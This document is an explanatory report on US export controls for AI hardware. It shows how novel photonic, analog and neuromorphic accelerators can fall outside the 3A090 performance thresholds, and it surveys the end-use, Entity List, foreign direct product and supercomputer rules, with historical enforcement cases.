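# End-use and end-user export controls as a backstop for AI hardware outside the performance thresholds

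## How export rules define an AI chip, and how new hardware falls outside

United States export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before they send certain processors, or computers that contain them, to certain countries and buyers. The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. BIS introduced the first controls aimed specifically at AI chips in October 2022 and has revised them every year since. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's effort to modernise its military as the justification for the original controls.

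The EAR define a controlled AI chip mainly by how many operations it performs per second, the bit length of those operations, and the area of silicon it uses. Lawyers call this a parametric definition, and an exporter can easily check a chip against it using the datasheet. But BIS designed these criteria around graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar digital chips, and some companies now build AI hardware that works differently. A photonic chip multiplies numbers by passing light through adjustable optical elements. An analog in-memory chip stores a neural network's weights in memory cells and multiplies there using electrical currents. In a spiking or neuromorphic chip, circuits exchange short pulses and do most of their work only when a pulse arrives. These novel accelerators can fall below the EAR's thresholds or have designs that the EAR's metrics don't fit.

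Chip A is a hypothetical photonic accelerator sold by a company in California. It has a grid of 128 × 128 optical elements, each of which performs one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 10 billion cycles per second (10 GHz), the grid performs about 164 trillion of these paired operations per second. With four-bit numbers, a precision at which many language models can run, the EAR's formula gives Chip A a score of about 1,311, below the 1,600 at which the entry for AI chips starts. A data centre operator in Shenzhen could order a thousand of these chips, and none would require a licence on the basis of its classification. Four of them in a server would together score more than 5,200, above the highest limit for one chip, but the limit applies to each chip separately.

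A chip that requires an export licence can still be sold abroad if BIS grants one. In January 2026 BIS made licences possible for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. The exporter must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient, that production for China will not take foundry capacity from US customers, and that the buyer has adequate security procedures. The chips must also pass independent testing in the United States. The seller of Chip A does not have to apply for a licence, so it does not have to make these certifications.

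### The order of questions

To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter checks whether the item is subject to the EAR, how it is classified, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will use it for.

An item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, is of US origin, or was made abroad with enough US content or technology. Chip A ships from California, so it is subject to the EAR wherever it goes. The foreign direct product rules extend US jurisdiction to some foreign-made chips because US technology or equipment helped to make them. The version for advanced computing covers chips that meet the limits of the AI chip entry. If a Canadian company made Chip A in Canada, the chip's low score would keep it out of that rule too, and it would be subject to the EAR only on some other ground.

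The exporter next classifies the product using the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips have the ECCN 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical goods. BIS's *Part 774* sets the order in which exporters review the list, so that two exporters with the same product should arrive at the same entry.

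An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own on the control list is classified as EAR99, as most ordinary consumer goods are. EAR99 items remain subject to the regulations, but the list imposes no specific control on them. A chip that falls outside 3A090 may instead be classified under 3A991, which covers various lesser integrated circuits. BIS controls 3A991 items only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not create a licence requirement for China. At this stage, neither classification would therefore require a licence for Chip A's customer in Shenzhen, although some of the rules on military use distinguish between the two.

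The destination decides whether a listed item needs a licence. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the latest rule, BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in November 2026. D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security and missile technology concerns. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

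None of this applies to Chip A, because the country rules cover only listed items and Chip A is not listed. Only the rules on recipients and uses could still restrict its export, because they can apply to an item whatever its classification.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The score in the Chip A example is its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which republished the whole of 3A090, gives the formula:

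TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computes D = A × B + C, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention that counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. So Chip A scores 2 × 163.84 × 4, or about 1,311.

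Some further instructions stop a manufacturer from choosing a flattering figure:

- If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.
- If it has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores.
- The rate is the highest that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.
- Where a chip can skip zeros in sparse data to go faster, the exporter uses the slower figure for dense data.

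A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on eight-bit integers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers.

The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Paragraphs .a and .b of 3A090 combine the two measures as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
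|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The density limits make it harder for a buyer to replace one large chip with several small, efficient ones, which a TPP limit alone would allow. A conventional modern chip with a TPP of 1,600 meets a.2 if its die measures 270 square millimetres or less, and it falls below the limit in b.2 only if its die is larger than 500 square millimetres. At a TPP of 2,400 or more, low density hardly helps a chip avoid the limits, because the die would have to exceed 1,500 square millimetres and standard lithography equipment prints at most about 858 in one exposure.

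Whether the entry covers a chip also depends on the intended market. Under a note to the entry, paragraphs .a and .b do not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 unless its maker designs or markets it for data centres. Another note extends this exclusion to several related entries, including 4A090, which covers computers that contain such chips. A chip below that threshold that is designed and marketed for cameras or telephone masts may therefore fall outside the list, as may the equipment that contains it.

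Paragraph .c of the same entry covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use to hold data close to the processor. It does not apply to a package that combines memory and logic if the package's dominant function is processing, so it does not cover a novel accelerator just because the accelerator contains memory.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the original list of parameters with the present .a and .b, partly in response to comments that few people could understand the 2022 rule. It described the new text as simpler to calculate. The amendments since then have mostly concerned other things. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline for chip designers to 31 December 2026. The most recent rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also amends the part of the EAR that holds the control list, but neither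 the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a change to the TPP or density limits. BIS again chose TPP as the unit for a new threshold on data centres.

### Why only some silicon counts

The applicable die area includes only logic dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors. A planar transistor lies flat on the surface of the silicon. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current stands up from the surface, usually as a thin fin, and the gate that switches it wraps around several sides. This controls the current better and lets manufacturers pack smaller transistors more closely. Most large foundries switched to non-planar transistors at the generation they call 16 or 14 nm, and a 28 nm process is still planar.

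The definition does not say why it counts only the advanced die area, but the arithmetic suggests the reason is to stop designers from lowering a chip's performance density by adding older silicon. Suppose a modern chip has a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 300 square millimetres. Its density is 6.7, which puts it in paragraph .a. If all silicon counted, the designer could add 400 square millimetres of cheap, older silicon to the package, which would lower the density to 2.9 and take the chip out of the entry altogether without reducing its performance.

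There is probably a second reason. A digital chip made on an old process needs far more area and energy to do the same work, so a data centre full of such chips would be a poor substitute for one with modern chips, and BIS had little cause to worry about them. This reasoning is much weaker for novel accelerators. A photonic or analog chip gets most of its speed from optical elements or memory cells and depends less on small transistors, so one made on an old process is not necessarily weak.

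For a wholly planar chip, the performance density formula divides by zero, and 3A090 does not address that case. An exporter could conclude that the chip has no performance density and so cannot meet a condition that requires one. An exporter could also argue that the density is unlimited, because it rises without end as the area shrinks, and that the chip therefore exceeds every limit. The first reading is more natural, because a definition that leaves out older, planar silicon would make little sense if it ranked an entirely planar chip as the densest of all. An exporter who wants certainty can ask BIS for an official classification. The uncertainty ends at a TPP of 4,800, because a.1 has no density condition and covers planar chips too.

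This matters more in practice now that the manufacturing route that remains most open to Chinese designers uses planar transistors, for which performance density has no defined value. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that, after the November rule, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC would mostly limit Chinese designers to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, both of which are planar, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

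### Three example chips

Chips B and C, like Chip A, are hypothetical, and the figures for all three are assumptions. Chip B is an analog in-memory chip on planar 28 nm silicon, with a TPP of 2,000. Chip C is a digital spiking chip with 20 billion transistors, made on a non-planar 7 nm process. Engineers have not agreed on a TPP for Chip C, and how they should count the operations of such devices is a separate question.

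| Chip | TPP | Non-planar logic area | Position under 3A090.a and .b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 4 bits | about 1,311 | none | below every limit |
| A, at 8 bits | about 2,621 | none | TPP high enough for a.2, b.1 and b.2; density has no value |
| B | 2,000 | none | TPP high enough for a.2 and b.2; density has no value |
| C | not agreed | the whole die | neither measure can be worked out |

Chip A appears twice because its result depends heavily on bit length, which can come down to one line in a datasheet. If the hardware accepts only four-bit numbers, it falls well outside the entry. If it also accepts eight-bit numbers at the same speed, its TPP doubles, and the higher figure counts. It then falls outside only on the more natural reading of the density formula, or because its maker does not sell it for data centres.

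Chip B would be controlled if its old silicon counted as applicable die area. Its density would be 5.0 on a die of 400 square millimetres, which is within b.2, and 6.7 on a die of 300, which is within a.2. The result also depends on what else is in the package. Suppose the designer adds a modern digital die of 100 square millimetres to manage the flow of data. The formula then divides the whole TPP by the area of that die alone. The density becomes at least 20, and Chip B meets a.2 if its maker sells it for data centres. The same would happen to Chip A at eight bits. A designer who wants to keep a chip off the control list therefore has a reason to leave modern silicon out of the package, even where it would improve the product.

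For Chip C, the top half of the fraction is missing. The die area is easy to measure, but the chip's circuits add up incoming pulses at a rate that depends on the data, and a peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations may not correspond to anything the chip does. Its maker could publish a low figure, a high one or none. The EAR take the manufacturer's highest claim as the rate, so if the maker claims nothing, the exporter has no obvious starting point.

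### Three ways of escape

These chips miss the entry for different reasons, and BIS would need a different remedy for each.

New hardware may fall outside the rules because its TPP is too low. Chip A has a well-defined TPP at four bits, but it is below the limit of 1,600. BIS could lower the limit, but it would then also control every conventional data centre chip in the same range, including many that nobody regards as a threat.

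The number may not describe the device, as with Chip C and with Chip B's density. A lower limit would not cover Chip C, because there is no agreed value to compare with the limit. BIS would have to write a different measure, perhaps one based on how fast a chip completes a standard task, or publish instructions on how to calculate the existing one.

A device may also fall outside the rules because no entry lists its type. But 3A090 covers many types of chip, and a note to the entry includes neural processors, in-memory processors, accelerators and application-specific chips in general. Chip B's unusual design therefore doesn't exempt it, though it could still fall outside the entry if its performance is below the thresholds.

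A photonic chip is harder to classify because paragraphs .a and .b cover only integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". A purely optical or analog chip might have none. Most practical designs include digital circuits to control the device and convert signals, so an exporter would have to decide whether these count as a digital processing unit. If they do, the exporter probably has to include the optical part in the TPP, because the formula adds up all the processing units on the chip, with no exception for non-digital ones. If they do not, the chip is outside both paragraphs, even if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

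Under the EAR, the Commerce Department can control an unlisted device without relying on performance figures. With the agreement of the Departments of Defense and State, it can place the item in a special series, coded 0A521 for physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires that the item give at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. The listing may identify the item by model number or more broadly. However, BIS must first know about the device, and an exporter who needs no licence has no reason to report it.

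### The rules that remain

When a chip falls outside 3A090, a licence requirement can still arise from its use, its buyer or its manufacturer. The main rules are these:

- Catch-all rules, which go back to 1990, require a licence for otherwise unlisted items when the exporter knows, or is aware of a high probability, that they will serve a weapons programme or certain military purposes.
- The Entity List names companies and institutions to which exports need a licence, in most cases for every item subject to the EAR.
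- The supercomputer rule of October 2022 requires a licence for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, and BIS later extended it to the rest of Country Group D:5 and Macau.
- Under the foundry presumption of January 2025, chip manufacturers and packaging companies must treat an advanced logic chip as a 3A090.a item until they can show otherwise in one of a few prescribed ways.
- BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on specified exports whatever the TPP of the chip.
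- An affiliates rule that BIS wrote in 2025 extends Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed parties own at least half.
- The data centre rule of November 2026 restricts the supply of computing power to Chinese companies from abroad, but Morrison Foerster notes that it covers only items in 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, so a chip that has escaped those entries escapes this rule as well.

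## Catch-all rules and named buyers, 1990 to 2021

The oldest rules that could require a licence for an unlisted chip come from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they depend on what the buyer will do with an item. *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech by a Commerce Department official (Nilsson, 2000), dates the first of them to the early 1980s. The United States had noticed that goods that normally needed no licence could help a foreign government build weapons of mass destruction, so it began to require licences for those bound for nuclear programmes.

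These rules mattered more as the control lists shrank. The government removed many items from the lists as the Cold War ended, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By Nilsson's count, more than 95 per cent of US exports were then EAR99 items.

### Iraq and the unlisted goods

Iraq's weapons programmes showed how much a determined buyer could do with unlisted goods. In 1981 Iraq chose an old method of enriching uranium, electromagnetic separation, partly because the main equipment and software for it were not on suppliers' nuclear control lists. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of National Export Control Regulations and Laws*, from the Institute for Science and International Security's website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, reports that by 1991 the programme had bought machine tools, large presses, furnaces,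 welding equipment and electrical gear abroad without telling suppliers what the goods were for. Western intelligence agencies also missed the programme, and its extent became known only when United Nations inspectors entered Iraq after the Gulf War.

A company that chose a photonic chip today because the chip needs no licence would be doing much the same thing. Control lists cover the technology that governments expect buyers to want, so a buyer who can use a different technology can buy items that are not listed.

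According to the same website, a seller once got around a limit by changing a number. In 1985 the West German export office refused H+H Metalform a licence to sell a metal-forming machine to a Russian company because it suspected that the buyer would make rocket casings or parts for uranium centrifuges. Shortly afterwards H+H applied again for the same customer. The machine was just as capable, but the new application listed a lower power rating, at which the law required no licence. Chip A's maker has a similar opportunity when it decides whether to mention eight-bit operation in the datasheet.

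Milhollin (1990), in *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, told a House subcommittee about American furnaces bound for Iraq that only White House intervention had stopped. In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. It extended the licence requirement for nuclear uses to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, and it threatened penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped such programmes. In the same statement, President Bush approved several long-delayed sales of high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, on condition that safeguards kept them in peaceful civilian use.

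The government issued the main regulations in March 1991. The White House (1991) described them as applying to exporters who "know or are informed" that they are assisting a foreign weapons programme. The rules still apply both when exporters recognise the problem themselves and when the government informs them of it, which it now often does through an is-informed letter.

The original catch-alls covered weapons of mass destruction and missiles, but not ordinary military uses. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) partly filled this gap for China. It required a licence when an exporter knew that an item would have a military end use there, but only for about 20 products and related technologies in 31 full or partial entries of the control list. The rule did not cover EAR99 items. In 2020 BIS added more entries, including 3A991, and extended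 the rule to military users as well as military uses. A 2021 rule on military intelligence applies to any item subject to the EAR.

### What an exporter has to know

Most of these rules depend on the exporter's knowledge, a term that section 772.1 of the EAR defines more broadly than its everyday meaning. Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, quotes the definition and traces its central idea to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, where it has applied since 1988 to companies that pay bribes through agents. It was added to the EAR in 1996. Chip A can illustrate the parts of the definition, since its maker might worry that a customer will use the chip to guide missiles.

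- **Actual knowledge.** The exporter knows that a fact exists or is substantially certain to occur. The customer has written that the chips will go into a missile's guidance system.
- **Awareness of a high probability.** Nobody has told the exporter, but the customer shares an address with a missile institute and its engineers keep asking how the chip copes with vibration and extreme heat. The exporter does not have to be sure.
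- **Conscious disregard.** A sales manager reads those questions, sees what they suggest and carries on without asking about them.
- **Wilful avoidance.** The manager tells the sales team never to ask customers what the chips are for.

Under the definition, conscious disregard and wilful avoidance are evidence from which BIS or a court can infer that the exporter was aware of a high probability, not separate offences. The same definition also covers phrases such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe" elsewhere in the regulations.

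In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", which would have made it easier to hold a careless exporter responsible. BIS never adopted the changes. An exporter who misses what a more careful one would have noticed therefore has a defence, unless something suggests deliberate blindness.

BIS explains how to apply the standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR and lists red flags that the stated use or buyer may be false. For example, a customer may refuse to discuss the end use, offer cash for an expensive item that would normally be financed, or decline installation and training. A freight forwarder may be listed as the final destination. The product may also not fit the buyer's business, as in Nilsson's example of a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer.

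If there are no red flags, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate further. If there is a red flag, the exporter must look into it, and must apply for a licence or drop the sale unless it finds a satisfactory explanation. The guidance also forbids self-blinding, which means cutting off information that would normally reach the company. A firm that tells its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use is not protected by its ignorance, and BIS usually treats such a policy as grounds for a heavier penalty.

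The weak point of catch-all rules for AI hardware is that an ordinary order looks much like a suspicious one. An order for a thousand accelerators is normal for a data centre operator. The same chips can run a shopping assistant or analyse satellite images for an army, and the order would not reveal the military use. The maker of a new kind of chip may learn more than most sellers, because early customers usually need its engineers to help adapt their software. That makes it harder for the company to claim it did not know the end use, but it helps only if the customer is honest about the software.

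### Computers for Russian weapons laboratories

Two cases from the 1990s tested the knowledge standard on computers that many buyers could import freely. The government then measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the limits introduced in January 1996. A civilian buyer in Russia or China could receive a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit was 2,000 for a buyer that raised military or proliferation concerns. The nuclear catch-all also applied, to computers of any speed.

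IBM's Russian subsidiary began talks in early 1995 to sell computers to Arzamas-16, a laboratory it knew did research on nuclear explosives. According to the Justice Department's account in USIS's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM applied for a US licence in February 1996 for one RS/6000 machine. It also needed Germany's permission because the computer would ship from there, and the German government refused in May.

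Also in about May, the subsidiary opened talks with a Russian company called Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's agent, about a network of smaller RS/6000 machines. It arranged for the laboratory's employees to see a similar network at a Japanese government site. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers with two high-speed switches, worth about $1.5 million in all, knowing that they would go to Arzamas-16. Trucks delivered them there in early October. In mid-October the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant the original licence, and in November an employee of the subsidiary helped install the 16 machines. Another computer, worth about $600,000, followed in February 1997.

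*IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reported that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the machines were for oil field research. Prosecutors did not accuse the parent company of wrongdoing. The subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and paid the maximum criminal fine, $8.5 million, and the maximum civil penalty, $171,000. The criminal fine was about four times its revenue from the sales. The Commerce Department also imposed a two-year export ban but suspended it.

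In its guilty plea, the subsidiary admitted that it had reason to believe the 17 machines would help, directly or indirectly, in work on nuclear explosives. Having reason to believe this was enough to make a licence necessary, regardless of any machine's speed.

In September 1996, Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sold four Power Challenge machines to Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other main laboratory for nuclear warhead design. *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, reported that each could reach 4.4 billion operations per second with all its processors fitted. That speed, 4,400 MTOPS, was above the limit for buyers of concern but below the limit for civilian ones, so a Russian weather service could have bought the same model without a licence. At almost the same time as Silicon Graphics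 shipped its machines, the White House turned down licence applications from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell similar computers to the laboratory.

A vice president of Silicon Graphics said that the company had not applied because it did not know Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. But the Commerce Department had published a guide to Russian military sites in 1995 that listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". The company had also accepted that the intended use was "modelling of earth water pollution caused by extension of radioactive substance", which Silicon Graphics (1997) called environmental research in a public statement. That description gives an exporter good reason to ask why the customer has radioactive substances.

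The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, charged that Silicon Graphics "knew or had reason to know" that the sale needed a licence. The charges also covered memory upgrades that the company had shipped to the laboratory in January 1997. BIS later announced that the company had pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines. The company paid another $182,000 to settle civil charges, some of which concerned sales to other countries. The settlement came more than five years after the computers were shipped.

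The authorities had unusually good evidence in both cases, because the buyers were the two best-known weapons laboratories in Russia and IBM's subsidiary had already asked for permission to supply one of them. But the penalties came too late to keep the computers out of Russia. Russia refused to return the IBM machines, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reported that a later agreement with the US Department of Energy moved 16 of them to a civilian computing centre.

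GAO saw a more general problem in the 1996 rules. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military, and often only the government had the information to tell. The number of computer export licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Congress partly reversed the change by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, which gave officials 10 days to object. It also required inspections after delivery, but China did not allow them, and GAO pointed out that an inspector could confirm where a computer was but not how it was being used.

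### How an Entity List entry works

The government can spare exporters some of this guesswork by naming the buyers it is worried about. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*, the 1990 initiative already included a licence requirement for any goods going to companies, ministries or projects publicly listed as involved in proliferation. But the government did not publish its Entity List until February 1997, and the first entry was Ben-Gurion University in Israel.

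The two Russian laboratories were added to the list in June. The rule in the Federal Register (1997) required a licence for "all items subject to the EAR" and also covered related institutes in the same two towns. RFE/RL reported that the disclosure of the Russian purchases had led Congress to press for publication. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, who had testified about the furnaces, called the list "better than nothing" but incredibly small.

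The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decide who goes on the list through a committee that Commerce chairs. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add an entry and a unanimous vote to remove or change one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee does not have to prove that the company broke a law. The list originally concerned weapons of mass destruction, but BIS (2008) broadened the grounds for listing and set out a procedure for listed parties to request removal.

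An entry requires exporters to get a licence when the listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. This is not an outright ban on trade, but for many entries BIS presumes that it will refuse the application. Licence exceptions, which let exporters skip an application in certain standard situations, are unavailable unless the entry allows them. The exporter needs a licence regardless of what it knows about the use, even if the purpose is harmless.

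Each entry specifies which items it covers, so it can also reach beyond the list of controlled goods. BIS's *Entity List* gives the example of an EAR99 item that could otherwise go to the same country without a licence. If the entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the exporter needs a licence for that item too. Other entries are narrower. Under the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (2004), exporters needed a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, while the entry for the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center excluded EAR99 items.

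Classification still matters for the three example chips, though less than under 3A090. The table shows how the rules applied at the end of 2021 to a buyer in China, assuming the chip is subject to the EAR and below the limits later set in 3A090.

| Buyer, and what the seller knows | Chip in 3A991 | Chip in EAR99 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre operator, no red flags | no licence | no licence |
| Known use in weapons of mass destruction or missiles | licence | licence |
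| Known military use or user | licence | no licence |
| Known military-intelligence use or user | licence | licence |
| On the Entity List for all items | licence | licence |
| On the Entity List, EAR99 items excluded | licence | no licence |

The table does not use TPP, so the doubts about how to measure the three chips do not affect it. But the most common kind of sale, shown in the first row, remains unrestricted for all three. The Entity List also does not apply to a foreign-made chip outside US jurisdiction, such as a version of Chip A made in Canada, unless a separate rule brings the chip under that jurisdiction.

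### Supercomputer builders on the list

In February 2015 BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Guangzhou, Changsha and Tianjin to the Entity List, with a licence requirement for all items subject to the EAR. The university had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, for the Guangzhou centre from Intel parts, including 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators. BIS's stated reason was that the university had used US components to build Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, both of which BIS believed served nuclear explosive activities.

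The government told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence to supply the project, an early use of the "is informed" power on AI-era hardware. Intel applied, and the government refused. Intel could still sell the same accelerators to other customers in China, because the restriction applied to the buyer rather than the chip.

That let the government act on hardware far below any performance limit it has since set. Each of the Xeon Phi accelerators in Tianhe-2 could perform about one trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Under the TPP formula used since 2022, each would score about 64, a twenty-fifth of the lowest limit in 3A090. Even a chip with a very low score can matter to a weapons programme, depending on how many the buyer connects and what the buyer uses them for.

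The university responded by designing a replacement. Its Matrix-2000 accelerator has 128 cores and a peak speed of almost 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, more than twice that of the Intel part. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, used 35,584 Matrix-2000 accelerators but kept Intel's main processors. The upgrade raised the machine's measured speed from 33.9 to 61.4 quadrillion operations per second, and it ranked fourth among the world's fastest computers in June 2018.

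The listing delayed the project. The builders had hoped to finish the upgrade in about 2015, and the replacement accelerators arrived roughly two years later. But the episode is poor evidence that naming a buyer keeps it from getting computing power in the long run. The university was already an experienced chip designer, and the ban gave its accelerator a guaranteed customer. Meanwhile, another Chinese group took first place in the ranking in 2016 with Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors throughout. It is hard to say how much the listings accelerated China's work on its own processors, since the country had been trying to replace foreign ones for years.

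BIS listed five more organisations in June 2019. Two were Sugon, a large maker of servers and supercomputers, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. BIS noted that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers. The other three were companies in the Hygon group, which made server processors based on designs licensed from the American company AMD. The listing stopped AMD from providing further controlled help without a licence, but Hygon already had the first design and went on to develop its own versions.

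In April 2021 BIS added seven organisations to the Entity List: the chip designer Phytium, two designers connected with the Sunway machines and four more national supercomputing centres. It said they had helped build supercomputers for China's military or its weapons programmes. Press reports at the time linked Phytium's processors to a supercomputer for research on hypersonic missiles at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. BIS had listed that centre in 1999, but it could apparently still get advanced computing through Phytium, which was not listed until 2021.

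### The Huawei rule of 2020

Phytium's chips also showed a limit of US jurisdiction. The company designed them in China, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. An ordinary Entity List entry covers items subject to the EAR, and a chip made in Taiwan is not subject to the EAR just because the factory uses American equipment. BIS had already faced this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and had written a new kind of rule to address it.

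BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American companies then needed licences to supply it, but TSMC could still make processors for Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon. For most exports to China, controlled US content brings a foreign-made product under the EAR only if that content makes up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. HiSilicon's chips contained much less than that.

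The United States had had foreign direct product rules since 1959, but they started from the product and its destination. The rule of May 2020 was the first to start from a buyer on the Entity List. BIS marked the entries for Huawei and its affiliates with "footnote 1" and extended its jurisdiction to certain foreign-made items on their way to these companies. For a chip, the May version worked in three steps:

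1. Huawei or one of its marked affiliates had designed the chip.
2. The factory had made it with equipment that was itself a product of specified US technology or software.
3. The exporter knew that the chip was going to Huawei or a marked affiliate.

Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the second step excluded very few chips. The first step left a larger gap, because Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. BIS closed that gap in August 2020 by extending the rule to those chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a product that Huawei makes, buys or orders, or if Huawei is a party to the sale. TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei in May 2020 and ended its shipments that September.

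The rule has no performance limit. If Huawei ordered the Canadian version of Chip A, the seller would probably need a US licence despite the chip's low score. A photonic chip is still made with machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material, and American companies supply many of them. The same applies to Chip B, whose older 28 nm process also relies on such machines, and to Chip C. BIS may still grant a licence for some items, because it reviews applications case by case if the item can support only telecommunications equipment below the 5G level.

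But the rule still applies only when a named company is involved and the seller knows or has reason to suspect it. The seller of the Canadian chip needs no licence to supply Huawei's unlisted competitors, or to supply a distributor that it has no reason to suspect is buying for Huawei. BIS also did not extend the rule to every listed company. When it added Phytium in April 2021, it left out the footnote, so the listing did not by itself require TSMC to get a licence for the processors it made in Taiwan. TSMC reportedly suspended new orders from Phytium anyway. In October 2022, BIS wrote a similar foreign direct product rule for Phytium and other supercomputer organisations, along with a rule that covered supercomputers regardless of owner.

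## The supercomputer end-use rule of October 2022

The supercomputer rule depends on the size of the machine that a chip will go into. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are bound for a supercomputer in China, whoever owns the machine. This applies even to many chips that it could otherwise sell there freely. BIS (2022) justified the rule mainly by citing China's use of such machines to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, but also mentioned military and surveillance uses of AI.

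BIS estimated that the new end-use section would bring in only five more license applications a year, compared with about 1,600 for the new list-based controls on AI chips and computers. Exporters had little reason to apply under the end-use section because BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial, so the low estimate does not show that BIS expected the rule to stop few sales.

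### The conditions for a licence

The rule is paragraph (a)(1) of section 744.23 of the EAR. BIS publishes the text in *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025). The November 2026 rule put its data centre control in a new section, 744.24, and Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes none to the supercomputer paragraph. An exporter needs a licence if four conditions are met:

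1. **Item.** The item is a chip in entry 3A001, 3A991, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 or 5A992, or a computer, electronic assembly or component in 4A003, 4A004, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 or 5A992.
2. **Activity.** Somebody will use it to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish a supercomputer, or will build it into a component or piece of equipment for one.
3. **Place.** The supercomputer is in, or on its way to, Macau or a country in Group D:5.
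4. **Knowledge.** The exporter knows this at the time of the export, in the broad sense that includes awareness of a high probability.

The same conditions apply to a company that sends the item on from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a country.

The activities cover almost everything that happens to a supercomputer during its life. They also cover a chip that reaches the machine indirectly. When BIS revised the rule in October 2023, it gave the example of a chip that goes into a server, which then goes into a supercomputer. The maker of Chip A, the photonic accelerator, therefore cannot avoid the rule by selling to a server manufacturer if it knows where the servers will go.

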